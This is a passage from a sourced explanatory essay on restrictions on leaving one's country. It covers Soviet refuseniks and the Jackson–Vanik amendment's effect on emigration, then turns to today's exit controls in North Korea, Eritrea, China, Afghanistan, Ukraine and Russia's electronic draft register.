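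The Soviet rule had no dependable limits of this kind. Zalmanson-Kuznetsov, in a teaching guide on the period, mentions 1971 guidelines under which people in secret work should leave their jobs three to five years before applying, but an applicant who had waited five years could not hold OVIR to those guidelines. Officials could also cite secrecy against people who worked outside weapons laboratories. *All‑encompassing secrecy* (2020), a study of the secrecy rules and the secret police, finds that state security agencies were present in most of the country's workplaces, so ordinary jobs could bring a person near something classified. If officials would not name the secret, the applicant could not show that she did not know it, or that it was out of date.

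An applicant who knew no secrets could also be refused because a relative did. The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Reform and Human Rights* (1988) reports that OVIR told some applicants to check whether any of their relatives had ever had access to secrets. In February 1987 a Moscow newspaper named refuseniks who would never be allowed to leave because of secrecy. By May 1988 at least three of them had permission to leave. It is hard to believe that their secrets had expired in fifteen months, and more likely that policy had changed.

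### What followed an application

Until 1991, Soviet law made "parasitism", living without a recognised job, a crime. A refusenik who was fired for applying to leave, and whom no other employer dared to hire, could therefore go to prison or into exile for not working.

Young men who wanted to leave risked conscription. A student became liable for it if he gave up his studies or his university expelled him, and the state could then refuse his next application to leave on the grounds that he had learned secrets in the army.

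The authorities could also put pressure on emigrants through relatives who stayed behind. JDOC, an Israeli website, describes the KGB's file on an Englishman, Albert Thompson, and his Soviet wife, Olga Bunelik. Security officers in Lviv had no grounds for keeping the couple in the country, so they planned to influence them through her remaining relatives. Such pressure was meant to discourage emigrants from criticising the Soviet Union in the Western press.

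These penalties also deterred people who never applied. The US paper on 1975 describes the harassment and job losses as designed to hold down the number of applications. In 1971 a Soviet journalist told readers of the *New York Times* that very few citizens wanted to leave. Low emigration did not show that the journalist was right, as Bader's point about the cost of moving implies. The number of refuseniks is also a poor guide to how many people wanted to leave, because it leaves out everyone who was afraid to apply. In the mid-1980s the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, an American campaign group, counted some 11,000 refuseniks, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *NCSJ Report Rebukes USSR for Hollow Humanitarian Moves*. It also thought that nearly 380,000 people had begun the process of applying.

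### The Leningrad hijacking

In 1970 a group of would-be emigrants decided to leave without OVIR's permission. Mark Dymshits, a former air force pilot, proposed taking over a twelve-seat plane on a domestic flight from Leningrad to Priozyorsk. The group would leave the crew there, tied up in sleeping bags under an awning, and Dymshits would fly on to Sweden. They had truncheons and a pistol that could not fire. The security police knew of the plan and arrested them before they could carry it out.

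Eleven people stood trial that December. Nine testified that they had only wanted to reach Israel, and A Chronicle of Current Events notes that six of the nine had repeatedly tried to leave through official channels. OVIR had refused them, or their employers had withheld the reference that OVIR required with an application. The head of the Riga OVIR had told one of them, Joseph Mendelevich, that he would never get out and would rot where he was.

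The charges included treason and theft of the aircraft, and the court sentenced Dymshits and Eduard Kuznetsov to death. Hijacking is a serious crime in any country, and Mendelevich himself told the court that his actions were criminal. But the prosecutor did not ask for treason convictions for all eleven defendants, though all had joined the same plan. He made an exception for Mendel Bodnya, who had shown remorse and, in the prosecutor's opinion, held no anti-Soviet beliefs. He asked that Bodnya be convicted under Article 83, illegal crossing of the border, and Bodnya got four years. Another defendant, Anatoly Altman, said in his final speech that he had applied to emigrate in 1969 and met with nothing worse than contempt, and that he could not see why the same wish was now a betrayal of the motherland.

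After protests at home and abroad, an appeal court replaced the death sentences with fifteen years in the camps. *A Chronicle of Current Events* records that the court did this on 31 December, a day after General Franco had spared a group of condemned Basques in Spain. Moscow released Dymshits and Kuznetsov in 1979 in exchange for Soviet intelligence officers in American prisons (Shindler, *Leningrad 1970*, 2020). Exit visas for Israel rose from about 1,000 in 1970 to about 14,300 in 1971, though it is uncertain how much of that rise was due to the trial.

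### The education tax

Many of the new emigrants had degrees. In August 1972 OVIR offices began to display a list of what graduates would have to pay the state for their education before they could leave:

| Place of study | Charge in rubles |
|---|---|
| Humanities institute | 4,500 |
| Technological institute | 7,700 |
| Medical school | 8,300 |
| Moscow University and other major universities | 12,000 |

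Emigrants with a doctorate owed another 1,700 rubles for each year of graduate study. An engineer from a technological institute who earned 120 rubles a month owed more than five years' gross pay, on top of the ordinary fees. Zalmanson-Kuznetsov adds that emigrants could not accept money from abroad to pay the charge.

The case for the tax was that the state had trained these people for free and was now losing them. Poorer countries have made the same complaint about doctors who emigrate. But Soviet graduates already had to work for three years wherever the state sent them, and emigrants gave up their pensions and property. Vladimir Mash, a Moscow economist, calculated that these losses came to more than the tax, according to the Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a refusenik's history of the episode.

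The same history prints minutes of a meeting of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on 20 March 1973. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was angry because the tax had given American senators a reason to block a trade agreement. He read out that 912 graduates had paid about 4.4 million rubles in 1972, and asked why the state needed such money. He wanted officials told orally to stop collecting the tax, since written instructions might reveal that this was a tactical step. Collection stopped that week, but Brezhnev did not propose repealing the tax, and the decree was still law in 1977.

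Brezhnev could give way on the payment because the state could still refuse exit visas, and a physicist who no longer owed 12,000 rubles still needed one to leave. At the same meeting, the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, said they should not let out people they wanted to keep, and Brezhnev agreed that both academicians and mid-level specialists should stay.

### Signing the Covenant and the Helsinki Final Act

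The Soviet Union ratified the Covenant in the same year, 1973, but this changed little for applicants. No Soviet court would review a refusal, and the country did not join the Optional Protocol until 1991, so before then a refusenik could not take her case to the Human Rights Committee. Officials could also cite the Covenant's national security exception to make the refusals they were already issuing look legitimate.

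In 1975 the Soviet Union joined the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania in signing the Helsinki Final Act, a political declaration on security and cooperation. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, describes the signing as the climax of more than a decade of Soviet effort to have the borders and governments of Eastern Europe confirmed. In return, the Soviet Union accepted modest language on emigration. The signatories agreed to treat requests for family reunification "in a positive and humanitarian spirit" and not to let applying affect an applicant's rights.

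Moscow changed some of its procedures to match the Helsinki commitments. It shortened the wait before a review, began refunding the application fee on repeated refusals, and indicated that the passport fee would fall from 400 to 300 rubles, although the commission could find no published regulation confirming the cut. One applicant, Yuri Shtern, reported that an official at OVIR, the visa office, in Leningrad agreed that he had all the rights proclaimed at Helsinki, but said that the decision came from above and that no instructions had arrived.

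The Final Act did give people a way to appeal, because governments would meet regularly to review one another's conduct, including on human rights. GAO calls this the first procedure of its kind. When one of these meetings opened in Belgrade in 1977, supporters of the Voikhansky family asked the delegates to help a child join his mother abroad, and argued that the case could not be an internal Soviet affair. But governments could only criticise one another at these meetings. The physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow in 1976 to monitor Soviet compliance, and the authorities kept him in prison or exile from 1977 to 1986.

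### The exit law of 1991

The state first published its grounds for refusal in a decree that took effect on 1 January 1987. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Soviets New Written Emigration Code* reports that the decree counted only a spouse, parent, child or sibling as family and provided no appeal. Applied strictly, it shut out most Soviet Jews, but officials were often more lenient. In some cities, a quarter or more of new applicants that year had no invitation from such a close relative. Officials could still start enforcing the rule strictly again.

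On 20 May 1991 the Soviet legislature passed a law that recognised, for the first time in domestic law, a citizen's right to leave and return. The vote was 320 to 37, after opponents had warned of a brain drain and the government had estimated that the cost would be enormous. The Los Angeles Times' *Emigration Law Passed by Soviets* (1991) reports that citizens would essentially need only a passport to leave, not an exit visa. Applicants no longer needed an invitation, and they could appeal if parents or former spouses withheld consent. From July 1991, Jews leaving for Israel kept their citizenship.

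The law still listed eight grounds for refusal, including unfinished court cases and conscription. It limited refusals based on secrecy to five years, but officials could extend the term. Human Rights Watch's *Russian Residence and Travel Restrictions* (1992) pointed out that the five years would presumably start only when the applicant left the sensitive job.

Most of the law was to take effect only on 1 January 1993, because the government had asked for time to print passports and staff the border. The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, and Russia put the law into force. Russia also set up a commission to hear appeals from people refused on secrecy grounds. Altshuler (1996), in *Human Rights and State Secrecy*, reports that the commission overturned about 90 per cent of the refusals that reached it. He ran a campaign group that brought such cases, and only the determined appealed, but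 the figure suggests that many secrecy refusals were poorly justified. In 1994 a Russian official counted about 6,000 people who were still barred from going abroad on secrecy grounds, most of whom wanted only a temporary trip.

*Relaxed Soviet Emigration Policy Proves Easier Said Than Done, Travelers Find* (1991), a Los Angeles Times article from the week the law passed, describes a young worker named Igor in the queue outside the American embassy. He had waited almost two years, and the law did not impress him because he would still need another country's permission to enter.

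Igor's complaint concerned a condition that no Soviet law could meet by itself. The older devices had between them attacked all six:

| Device | Condition attacked | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exit visa, backed by the treason article | Permission | Made leaving a favour, and leaving without it a crime |
| Secrecy ground | Permission | Could justify refusing almost anyone, for any length of time |
| Consent of parents and former spouses | Permission | Gave relatives a veto |
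| Unpublished rules and intercepted post | Knowledge | Kept applicants from learning what to do, or that an invitation had come |
| Fees and the education tax | Means | Cost months or years of pay |
| Required invitation | Destination | Ruled out countries where the applicant had no relatives |
| Renunciation of citizenship | Destination | Took away the one country bound to readmit the emigrant |
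| Dismissal, parasitism charges, conscription, pressure on relatives | Safety from reprisal | Punished applicants and their families, and deterred others |
| Spoken refusals and no court review | Enforcer | Left nobody at home who could overrule OVIR on an applicant's behalf |

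## Did the Jackson–Vanik amendment open the Soviet border?

Refuseniks could not challenge OVIR's decisions in court, and OVIR took its orders from the Soviet leadership, so they looked abroad for someone who could put pressure on the leaders and found the US Congress. In autumn 1972, soon after the education tax appeared, Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny normal trade terms to communist countries that kept their people in. Their amendment became law on 3 January 1975 as part of the Trade Act of 1974. It is the best-known example of linkage, which means making a benefit to another state depend on that state's conduct in a different field.

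Jackson told the Senate that the right to leave in the Universal Declaration had inspired him. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development* quotes his later defence of the law: "All we were doing was implementing international law." But the Declaration gives no state the job of enforcing it, so Congress had in effect taken on that job itself.

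### What the law says

The amendment is now a section of Title 19 of the U.S. Code, *Customs Duties*. A country breaks its terms by denying citizens "the right or opportunity to emigrate", by putting more than a nominal tax on emigration or the papers needed for it, or by charging people more than a nominal sum because they want to leave for the country of their choice. Congress aimed the rules on charges at the education tax. Read literally, they would also cover the ordinary Soviet fees for a passport and exit visa.

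A country in breach cannot get normal tariffs on goods it sells to the United States. It also cannot receive American government credits, credit guarantees or investment guarantees, and the President may not sign a commercial agreement with it.

The law applies to any "nonmarket economy country", which Congress did not define. In *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a survey for Congress's research service, Pregelj (2005) infers from practice that the term meant the communist countries that did not have normal tariffs when the law took effect. Poland and Yugoslavia were exempt because they already had them. The official list dated from the early 1950s and still included Tannu Tuva, a small republic that the Soviet Union had annexed in 1944. The law did not penalize dictatorships that had never been communist for preventing their people from leaving.

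The Soviet Union had paid the higher tariffs since 1951, so the amendment only withheld a reduction that President Nixon had promised.

A country can get the reward in two ways. If the President reports to Congress that it is not in breach, it qualifies for as long as he repeats the report every June and December. If it is in breach, he can waive the requirement, provided he reports that a waiver will promote free emigration and that he has received assurances about the country's future practice. Waivers must be renewed every year.

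In practice the White House decides which countries qualify. Congress originally kept a veto over renewals, but the Supreme Court struck down vetoes of this kind in June 1983. The Senate Finance Committee's *Hearing on Extension of the President's Authority to Waive Section 402* (1983), a staff memo, warned that the ruling had dramatically changed the balance between Congress and the President. To block a renewal, Congress now needs a joint resolution, which the President can refuse to sign. Pregelj reports that every attempt to block a renewal failed, and that no President ever formally declared a country in breach.

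The law opens with a reference to "fundamental human rights", but its conditions cover only emigration. A government could jail its critics and still qualify if it let people emigrate.

### How the bargain collapsed

In October 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed a trade agreement. The Soviet Union would repay $722 million of its wartime debt, and Nixon would ask Congress for normal tariffs on Soviet goods. Jackson's amendment could block those tariffs, and in December 1973 the House of Representatives voted 319 to 80 to withhold credits as well. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state, then had to negotiate with Jackson as well as with Moscow.

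Korey, who had worked for the law's passage, reports in his 2002 history *Jackson-Vanik* that during the negotiations the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, suggested 45,000 emigrants a year and the senators suggested 75,000. On 18 October 1974 Jackson announced a deal, set out in an exchange of letters. Kissinger wrote that the punishment of applicants would stop and that only people with security clearances would face limits, for a fixed period. Jackson replied with a letter setting that period at three years from their last contact with secrets and naming 60,000 emigrants a year as the minimum for initial compliance. A three-year limit would have removed OVIR's most useful ground for refusal.

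Eight days later Gromyko handed Kissinger a letter denying that Moscow had given any such assurances. Kissinger did not mention the letter when he testified to the Senate in December, and the Senate approved the waiver power by 88 votes to none.

Meanwhile Senator Adlai Stevenson III had amended a separate bill on the Export-Import Bank, which lends foreign customers money to buy American goods. His amendment capped new credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years, when Moscow had hoped for more than $1 billion over three. Kissinger later called the sum "peanuts in Soviet terms". The Jewish organisations that had campaigned for Jackson's amendment did not know the cap was coming. On 18 December, with the cap about to pass, the Soviet news agency published Gromyko's letter. In January Moscow repudiated the 1972 agreement, as reported in JTA's *Soviet Government Cancels Trade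 Agreement with the U.S* (1975).

Korey and the refusenik's history from the Wende Museum both blame the cap for this. The history argues that Stevenson had reduced the incentive until it no longer interested anyone in Moscow. The timing of the public break supports them, but Gromyko had already rejected Jackson's terms in private on 26 October, weeks before negotiators from both houses agreed on the cap. The Soviet leaders may have been willing to let more people leave but unwilling to be seen doing it on a senator's orders, and once the credits were gone they had little reason to accept the embarrassment.

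### The emigration figures

Tolts's *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (2021) gives yearly figures from 1970. Earlier numbers were small. JTA's *Soviet Aliya Figures* lists 224 arrivals in Israel in 1968 and 3,011 in 1969. The table shows Tolts's figures in thousands, and the totals are sums of his columns.

| Year | To Israel | Elsewhere | Total | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
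| 1970 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | Leningrad hijacking trial |
| 1971 | 13.0 | 0.05 | 13.05 | |
| 1972 | 31.4 | 0.25 | 31.65 | Education tax; trade agreement; Jackson's proposal |
| 1973 | 33.3 | 1.5 | 34.8 | Tax no longer collected; October war in the Middle East |
| 1974 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 20.6 | Congress passes the law in December |
| 1975 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 13.2 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
| 1976 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 | |
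| 1977 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 16.8 | |
| 1978 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 28.9 | |
| 1979 | 17.3 | 34.1 | 51.4 | Arms treaty signed in June; invasion of Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 21.5 | US grain embargo |
| 1981 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 9.5 | |
| 1982 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 | |
| 1983 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | |
| 1984 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.85 | |
| 1985 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 1.15 | Gorbachev takes office |
| 1986 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | |
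| 1987 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 8.2 | First published emigration rules |
| 1988 | 2.2 | 16.8 | 19.0 | |
| 1989 | 12.9 | 56.6 | 69.5 | |
| 1990 | 185.2 | 15.0 | 200.2 | |
| 1991 | 147.8 | 43.2 | 191.0 | Exit law; end of the Soviet Union |

Through 1988, "elsewhere" covers everyone who left on an Israeli visa but went to a country other than Israel, while from 1989 it covers only those who went to the United States or Germany. Other counts also differ, such as Korey's 213,000 for 1990. These differences matter little beside swings this large.

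### The law, quiet diplomacy or détente?

Korey credits the law, quoting Alan Dowty's *Closed Borders* (1987), which called it "the single most effective step" the United States had taken against restrictions on emigration. Nixon and Kissinger thought it had backfired. Nixon wrote in 1982 that Soviet leaders "will give more in private than they will in public", and Kissinger argued that they could not change a domestic policy at a foreign legislature's demand without damaging their authority. Others mainly credit détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers in the 1970s, or politics inside the Soviet Union.

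The amendment cannot explain why emigration took off, because the rise came first. Thirteen times as many people left in 1971 as in 1970, and Jackson did not propose the amendment until September 1972. The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration* says that Leonid Brezhnev relaxed the quotas in 1971 to improve relations with the West. It also says that emigration became a mass movement only after the law passed, but that must be wrong, because 1972 and 1973 each saw more departures than any year from 1974 to 1978.

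The threat of the law did have an effect in 1973. Brezhnev complained to the Politburo about the education tax four days after Jackson formally introduced the amendment in the Senate. According to the minutes printed by the Wende Museum, he also said that Kissinger had visited the Soviet ambassador, agreed that emigration was an internal Soviet matter, and then asked for help because Nixon could not get the trade bill through. Kissinger's quiet diplomacy therefore relied on Jackson's public threat. The Forward reports that the Soviet government issued more visas that year in the hope of stalling the amendment. This is the best evidence that linking trade to emigration worked, but it comes from a time when Moscow could still hope to stop the bill.

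Nixon's and Kissinger's best evidence is that emigration fell by about 60 per cent between 1973 and 1975, as Congress passed the law and Moscow rejected its terms. Nixon had warned American Jewish leaders in April 1973 that making the Soviets "back down before the whole world" would endanger his talks with them, according to a transcript in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. But Korey reports that Jewish emigration was already down by 40 per cent in the first half of 1974, months before the law passed, though after the House vote.

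The war of October 1973 had also made Israel a more frightening place to move to. According to the US government paper on 1975 in the Reagan Library, immigration to Israel from all countries dropped from about 59,000 in 1973 to about 20,000 in 1975. Soviet arrivals fell by three-quarters, by Tolts's figures, and subtracting them from the totals shows that immigration from the rest of the world fell by about half. Most of those other immigrants needed no exit visa, so a good part of the Soviet decline would probably have happened whatever Congress did, though this comparison is rough.

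Decisions by Soviet officials may explain the rest. Shindler wrote in *One-in-three Chance to Emigrate* in 1976 that officials were holding the total at about 14,000 a year, and the nearly equal figures for 1975 and 1976 are consistent with this.

A record 51,400 people left in 1979, when the law was in force and Moscow had still not accepted its terms. That is hard to explain if the law simply backfired. Korey argues that Moscow let them go because it wanted the Senate to ratify an arms treaty and had resumed talks with Washington about trade and credits. This may well be true, but it attributes the rise to détente as much as to the law. A President was likely to offer a waiver only when relations were good, so both explanations predict high emigration in the same years, and the figures cannot distinguish between them.

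JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration* describes a study by the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, which concluded from the monthly figures that Soviet leaders decided in the summer of 1979, before the invasion of Afghanistan, to cut emigration. Many writers blame the collapse that followed on the invasion and the American response to it, but if the study is right, these can only have made the decision harder to reverse.

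Jews were not the only people whom this decision affected. Vishnevsky and Zayonchkovskaya, in *Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*, give totals for the main groups of emigrants, which work out at these yearly averages:

| Group | 1971–80 | 1981–86 | 1987–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 24,900 | 2,800 | 75,300 |
| Germans | 6,400 | 3,300 | 77,100 |
| Armenians | 3,400 | 1,100 | 7,900 |

Emigration by all three groups fell and rose together, which suggests a general policy on exit rather than one aimed at Jews or Israel. This pattern does not count against the law, which protected every Soviet citizen. But average German emigration fell by only half, while average Jewish emigration fell by almost nine-tenths. West Germany traded heavily with Moscow and raised the issue of emigration quietly, so the smaller drop gives some support to Nixon's view, although far fewer Germans had been leaving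 to begin with.

Jews, Germans and Armenians made up 96 per cent of recorded emigrants between 1948 and 1990. Vishnevsky and Zayonchkovskaya say these emigrants had "politically powerful bridgeheads abroad". A Russian factory worker who wanted to leave had no homeland abroad and no foreign lobby to support him. Although the American law applied to him too, it did almost nothing to help him.

The rise in emigration after 1987 is the hardest to credit to the law. The law's terms had not changed since emigration's low in 1984, but the Soviet leadership had. Heitman, in *Soviet Jewish Emigration at a Crossroads*, attributes the record figures of 1990 and 1991 to Gorbachev's reforms and to the economic disorder and popular antisemitism that came with them. People were now free to leave and had new reasons to fear staying. According to a hearing notice from the U.S. House of Representatives (2002),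 the United States first gave Russia normal tariffs in 1992. Hundreds of thousands of people had already left by then.

Outside pressure could still have influenced Gorbachev, who wanted trade and arms agreements. *Suddenly, the Soviets Open the Door* (1989), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, presents the new figures as proof of the power of human rights arguments. JTA noted in 1987 that departures had increased in the year of a summit in Washington. We can't know whether Gorbachev would have moved more slowly without the law.

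The threat of the law helped to end the education tax and probably got some people out in 1973. The figures do not show that the law opened the border or that it kept people in. On the second point, the refuseniks' opinion deserves some weight, because they had more to lose than anyone in Washington if it did keep people in. In March 1973, 309 of them from six cities wrote in support of the amendment, at real risk. When Kissinger later said that the law had hurt Soviet Jews, seventy activists signed another letter defending it. These were the boldest people in the movement and may not have spoken for the rest.

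### Exits for sale

Korey approvingly describes the 1974 deal as an exchange of credits for emigrants. Other governments in Eastern Europe had been making more direct exchanges for years.

Romania's communist government charged Israel and West Germany for letting people emigrate. The historian Radu Ioanid documents in *The Ransom of the Jews* (2005) how Israel paid for Romanian Jews, at first with livestock and farm equipment and later with dollars. West Germany paid for more than 200,000 ethnic Germans between the late 1960s and 1989, and for a time it paid several times as much for a graduate as for an unskilled worker. Ion Mihai Pacepa, a Romanian intelligence chief who defected in 1978, recalled the country's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, calling Jews, Germans and oil Romania's best exports.

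West Germany also paid East Germany to release about 33,000 political prisoners between 1963 and 1989. Many of them were in jail for trying to leave. The usual price per prisoner rose from 40,000 marks to almost 96,000.

These payments got people out who might otherwise have waited for decades or died in prison, and it is hard to argue that the buyers should have refused. But nobody pays for people who can leave freely, so the money gave the seller a reason to keep the border closed. East Germany could also arrest more people at the border and sell their release. In terms of Bader's inequality, a foreign government was paying part of the cost of moving, and the money went to the state that had raised that cost.

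Romania was also the first country to get a waiver under the Jackson–Vanik amendment, in 1975. The United States liked Ceaușescu because he defied Moscow in foreign policy. In 1982 he introduced his own education tax on emigrants, payable in hard currency. President Reagan announced that Romania would lose its normal tariff rates, and Ceaușescu promised not to collect the tax. This is a clearer success for the amendment than anything in the Soviet record, because Romania already had the benefit and stood to lose it on a known date.

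The waiver, however, shared a weakness with the cash sales. It rewarded governments for letting people out, so each summer Romania could improve its chances of renewal by releasing some of those it had been holding back. Ceaușescu kept receiving American trade benefits while he restricted emigration and ran one of the harshest police states in Europe. He gave up the benefits himself in 1988 to escape the yearly criticism.

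Jackson's figure of 60,000 had a similar defect, because Moscow could have reached it by letting out people it was glad to lose while still refusing those it wanted to keep. The KGB study that The Forward describes suggests that Soviet officials pushed some people to leave, including pensioners, religious believers and people with criminal records, but refused to let employees of military industry and prominent scientists go.

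When President Carter raised emigration with Deng Xiaoping in 1979, Deng reportedly asked whether Carter would like ten million Chinese. The United States granted China a waiver the next year, when it wanted China as a partner against the Soviet Union.

### The law after the Soviet Union

The amendment continued to apply to the Soviet Union's successor states. President Clinton found Russia in full compliance in 1994, which ended the yearly waivers, but only Congress could remove Russia from the law altogether, and it did not do so until 2012.

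By 2002 the removal of the amendment's restrictions on Russia seemed close. President Bush had promised it to Vladimir Putin in return for help against terrorism, and the National Conference on Soviet Jewry supported it. Then in March Russia banned American poultry, officially because of salmonella, though congressional staff suspected revenge for American restrictions on steel. Half of all American poultry exports went to Russia, and 38 states sold chicken there. The amendment, which was about the right to leave, became a bargaining chip in the dispute. Korey records that the American ambassador asked whether this was the time to give Russia normal trade relations.

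Congress did not release Russia from the amendment until 2012, when Russia joined the World Trade Organization. Members owe one another normal tariffs without conditions of this kind, so American exporters stood to lose if the law stayed in place. The act that released Russia and Moldova also has in its title the name of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who died in a Moscow jail after exposing official fraud. It imposed visa bans and asset freezes on those involved in his death and in other abuses. In 2022 Congress withdrew normal tariffs from Russia again because of the invasion of Ukraine, under a separate law unrelated to emigration.

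The amendment still covers eight countries: Azerbaijan, Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, North Korea, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. The campaign to exempt more of them picked up in 2026. Haidar (2026), in *Jackson-Vanik Repeal Gains Momentum as U.S. Courts Central Asia*, connects it with growing American economic interest in Central Asia. The Uzbek news agency UZA (2026) reported that in July Senator Steve Daines called the restrictions an embarrassment to the United States and said he hoped Congress would pass a bill by the end of the year to exempt Azerbaijan and the four Central Asian states.

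The arguments for repeal are mostly about trade and strategy. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Takes Center Stage in U.S. House Critical Minerals Hearing* (2026) describes a nearly four-hour hearing in September on the region's minerals. Within a week, Kemelova (2026), in *US Lawmaker Urges End to Cold War-Era Trade Restrictions on Kazakhstan*, reported another call for repeal. As of October 2026 Congress had not passed it, although people have discussed repeal for Central Asia for many years (Azattyq Asia, *Почему отмену поправки Джексона — Вэника для Центральной Азии обсуждают много лет*).

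One reason may be that the law now has little effect on the United States. Presidents have long used reports and waivers to give these five countries normal tariffs, so few American voters would notice a repeal. A senator who wants something from Kazakhstan also gains leverage by delaying repeal.

The bill Daines supports would treat the five countries alike, although their exit policies differ. Kazakhs can generally travel abroad. For years, Turkmenistan's border officials have taken citizens off outbound flights without giving a reason, which is the kind of conduct Congress wrote Jackson–Vanik to punish. Eritrea still requires exit visas but has never been subject to the law, because it was not on a list of communist countries drawn up in the 1950s.

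## Who cannot leave today, and what reasons do states give?

The American list of communist countries is a poor guide to who cannot leave today. V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy, gives a fuller picture by scoring every country each year on how free its citizens are to go abroad. *Freedom of Foreign Movement in North America* explains that the indicator covers travel to and from a country as well as emigration. Experts on each country choose a level from 0, where the authorities rarely let anyone out and severely punish those who go anyway, to 4, where citizens can leave freely. A statistical model then combines their answers, adjusting for some experts being harsher than others.

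The scale measures how governments treat people more than what the law says. A country can require exit visas and still reach level 3 if it does not use them against political opponents. V-Dem scores men and women separately for movement inside a country but gives only one score for leaving it, so a rule that stops only women from leaving is averaged with men's freedom to leave and shows only partly in the score.

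V-Dem's world average rose steeply around 1990, when the communist governments of Europe opened their borders, and has changed much less since. The pandemic lowered other measures. The Cato Institute's *Global Human Freedom Remains Depressed Four Years after Pandemic Outbreak* reports notable reductions in freedom of movement, one of the twelve categories in its index of 165 countries. The index ranks China 149th and Russia 152nd for freedom overall.

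Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, says blanket bans on foreign travel like North Korea's are rare. But it has counted at least 55 governments that restrict the movement of their critics, according to Reason's *Restricting Freedom of Movement Is a Favorite Tool for Repressive Regimes* (2024). QoG's *Freedom of Foreign Movement and Travel* lists the usual methods, which include delaying passports, keeping lists of people to stop at the border, requiring special permits and revoking citizenship.

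### Five kinds of control

North Korea comes closest to sealing its border. Ordinary citizens cannot get a passport for private travel, and courts may treat an attempt to reach South Korea as treason. In January 2020 the government shut the border completely because of Covid, and later it ordered guards to shoot people who came near. It also built long stretches of new fence facing China, which are still there after the pandemic. South Korea counted 1,047 arrivals from the North in 2019, 63 in 2021 and 236 in 2024, and many recent arrivals had left years earlier and been living in China. The UN human rights office reported in September 2025 that the government had tightened its control over people's lives during the previous decade.

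Eritrea requires an exit visa and rarely gives one to people of an age for national service. The legal term of service is 18 months, but the government has kept many conscripts for years and some for decades, in the army or in badly paid civilian work. Getting a visa therefore depends on a discharge that nobody can predict. The UN's special rapporteur on Eritrea again described the service as indefinite in June 2025. A month later Eritrea asked the UN Human Rights Council to abolish the rapporteur's post, and the council refused by 25 votes to 4. Eritreans who fled and later need papers from an embassy may have to pay a 2 per cent tax on their income and sign a statement of regret.

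China lets most of its citizens travel but stops particular people. Its 2012 law on exit and entry allows officials to keep in the country criminal suspects, people a court has barred from leaving because of an unfinished civil case, and anyone who might endanger "national security and interests". The authorities took the artist Ai Weiwei's passport in 2011, during a crackdown on critics. He protested by putting flowers in a bicycle basket outside his studio every morning, and the police returned the passport in 2015.

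Chinese authorities also collect passports from whole groups. Many public employees, including teachers, must hand their passports to their employers and ask for them back before a trip. Officials recalled passports in Tibet in 2012 and in Xinjiang from 2016. In February 2025 Human Rights Watch reported that elsewhere in China, people from areas that officials associated with online fraud or illegal emigration were having trouble getting passports at all. Foreigners can be kept from leaving too, although the right covers leaving "any country". In July 2025 China confirmed that it was preventing Chenyue Mao, a Wells Fargo banker, from leaving because of a criminal case.

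In Afghanistan the Taliban require women to travel with a close male relative on long journeys, and since March 2022 they have told airlines not to carry women who travel alone. In August 2023 officials at Kabul airport turned back women who had scholarships to study in Dubai. A university had accepted these women, and they had a place to live and someone paying the fare. Of the six conditions, they lacked only permission to go, which depended on a husband, father or brother as much as on the state. In July 2025 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Taliban leaders for persecuting women and girls, and named freedom of movement among the rights they had taken away.

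Ukraine is the hardest of the five cases to judge because it is a democracy defending itself against an invasion. When Russia attacked in February 2022, Ukraine stopped most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving, with exceptions for groups such as disabled men and fathers of three or more children. In August 2025 the cabinet opened the border to men aged 18 to 22. Polish border guards recorded nearly 100,000 entries by Ukrainian men of that age in about two months.

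The exception remains in force, and young men must show certain documents at the border to use it, according to *Выезд за границу до 25 лет* (2026) from the Ukrainian channel 24 Канал. By May 2026, the channel was reporting that the departure of young people had hurt Ukrainian businesses. Позняковская (2026), in *Выезд за границу для мужчин до 24 лет*, describes a petition from that October that asked the cabinet to let men of 23 and 24 leave as well. The rules have not changed for the oldest men. 24 Канал's *Виїзд за кордон та мобілізація чоловіків 50* (2026) reports that those between 50 and 60 still need one of the listed exceptions.

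When a state bans leaving but allows exceptions, people also start to buy and sell those exceptions. Within months of the invasion, Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention published a study of corrupt schemes for leaving the country under martial law.

### Russia's electronic draft register

In all of these countries, an official or a soldier has to decide who can leave. Russia has been trying to automate much of that work.

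When Russia mobilised reservists in September 2022, men who did not want to fight could leave the country, or stay and ignore the summons. Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026) notes that ignoring it risked a fine of only 3,000 rubles. Officials had to deliver a paper summons in person, so a man could also avoid one by living somewhere other than his registered address. Parliament passed a law in April 2023 to close these gaps, and the government built a register to apply it.

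The process begins with the register, which is meant to hold each man's registered and actual address, job, education, family status, health, property, taxes and court history, according to *Electronic military register*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Under a decree of April 2024, it is updated automatically from other state databases and can be used to put men on the military rolls without their asking, according to a Russian municipal summary. It seems to work better than some men expected. Meduza's *Russia’s military registry now knows where draft-age men actually live* (2026) describes a conscript registered in the Murmansk region who found that the register had the address of his rented home in Tatarstan, though neither he nor his relatives had given it to an enlistment office. Another man whose actual address appeared in the register had once given it to a clinic and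 to the traffic police.

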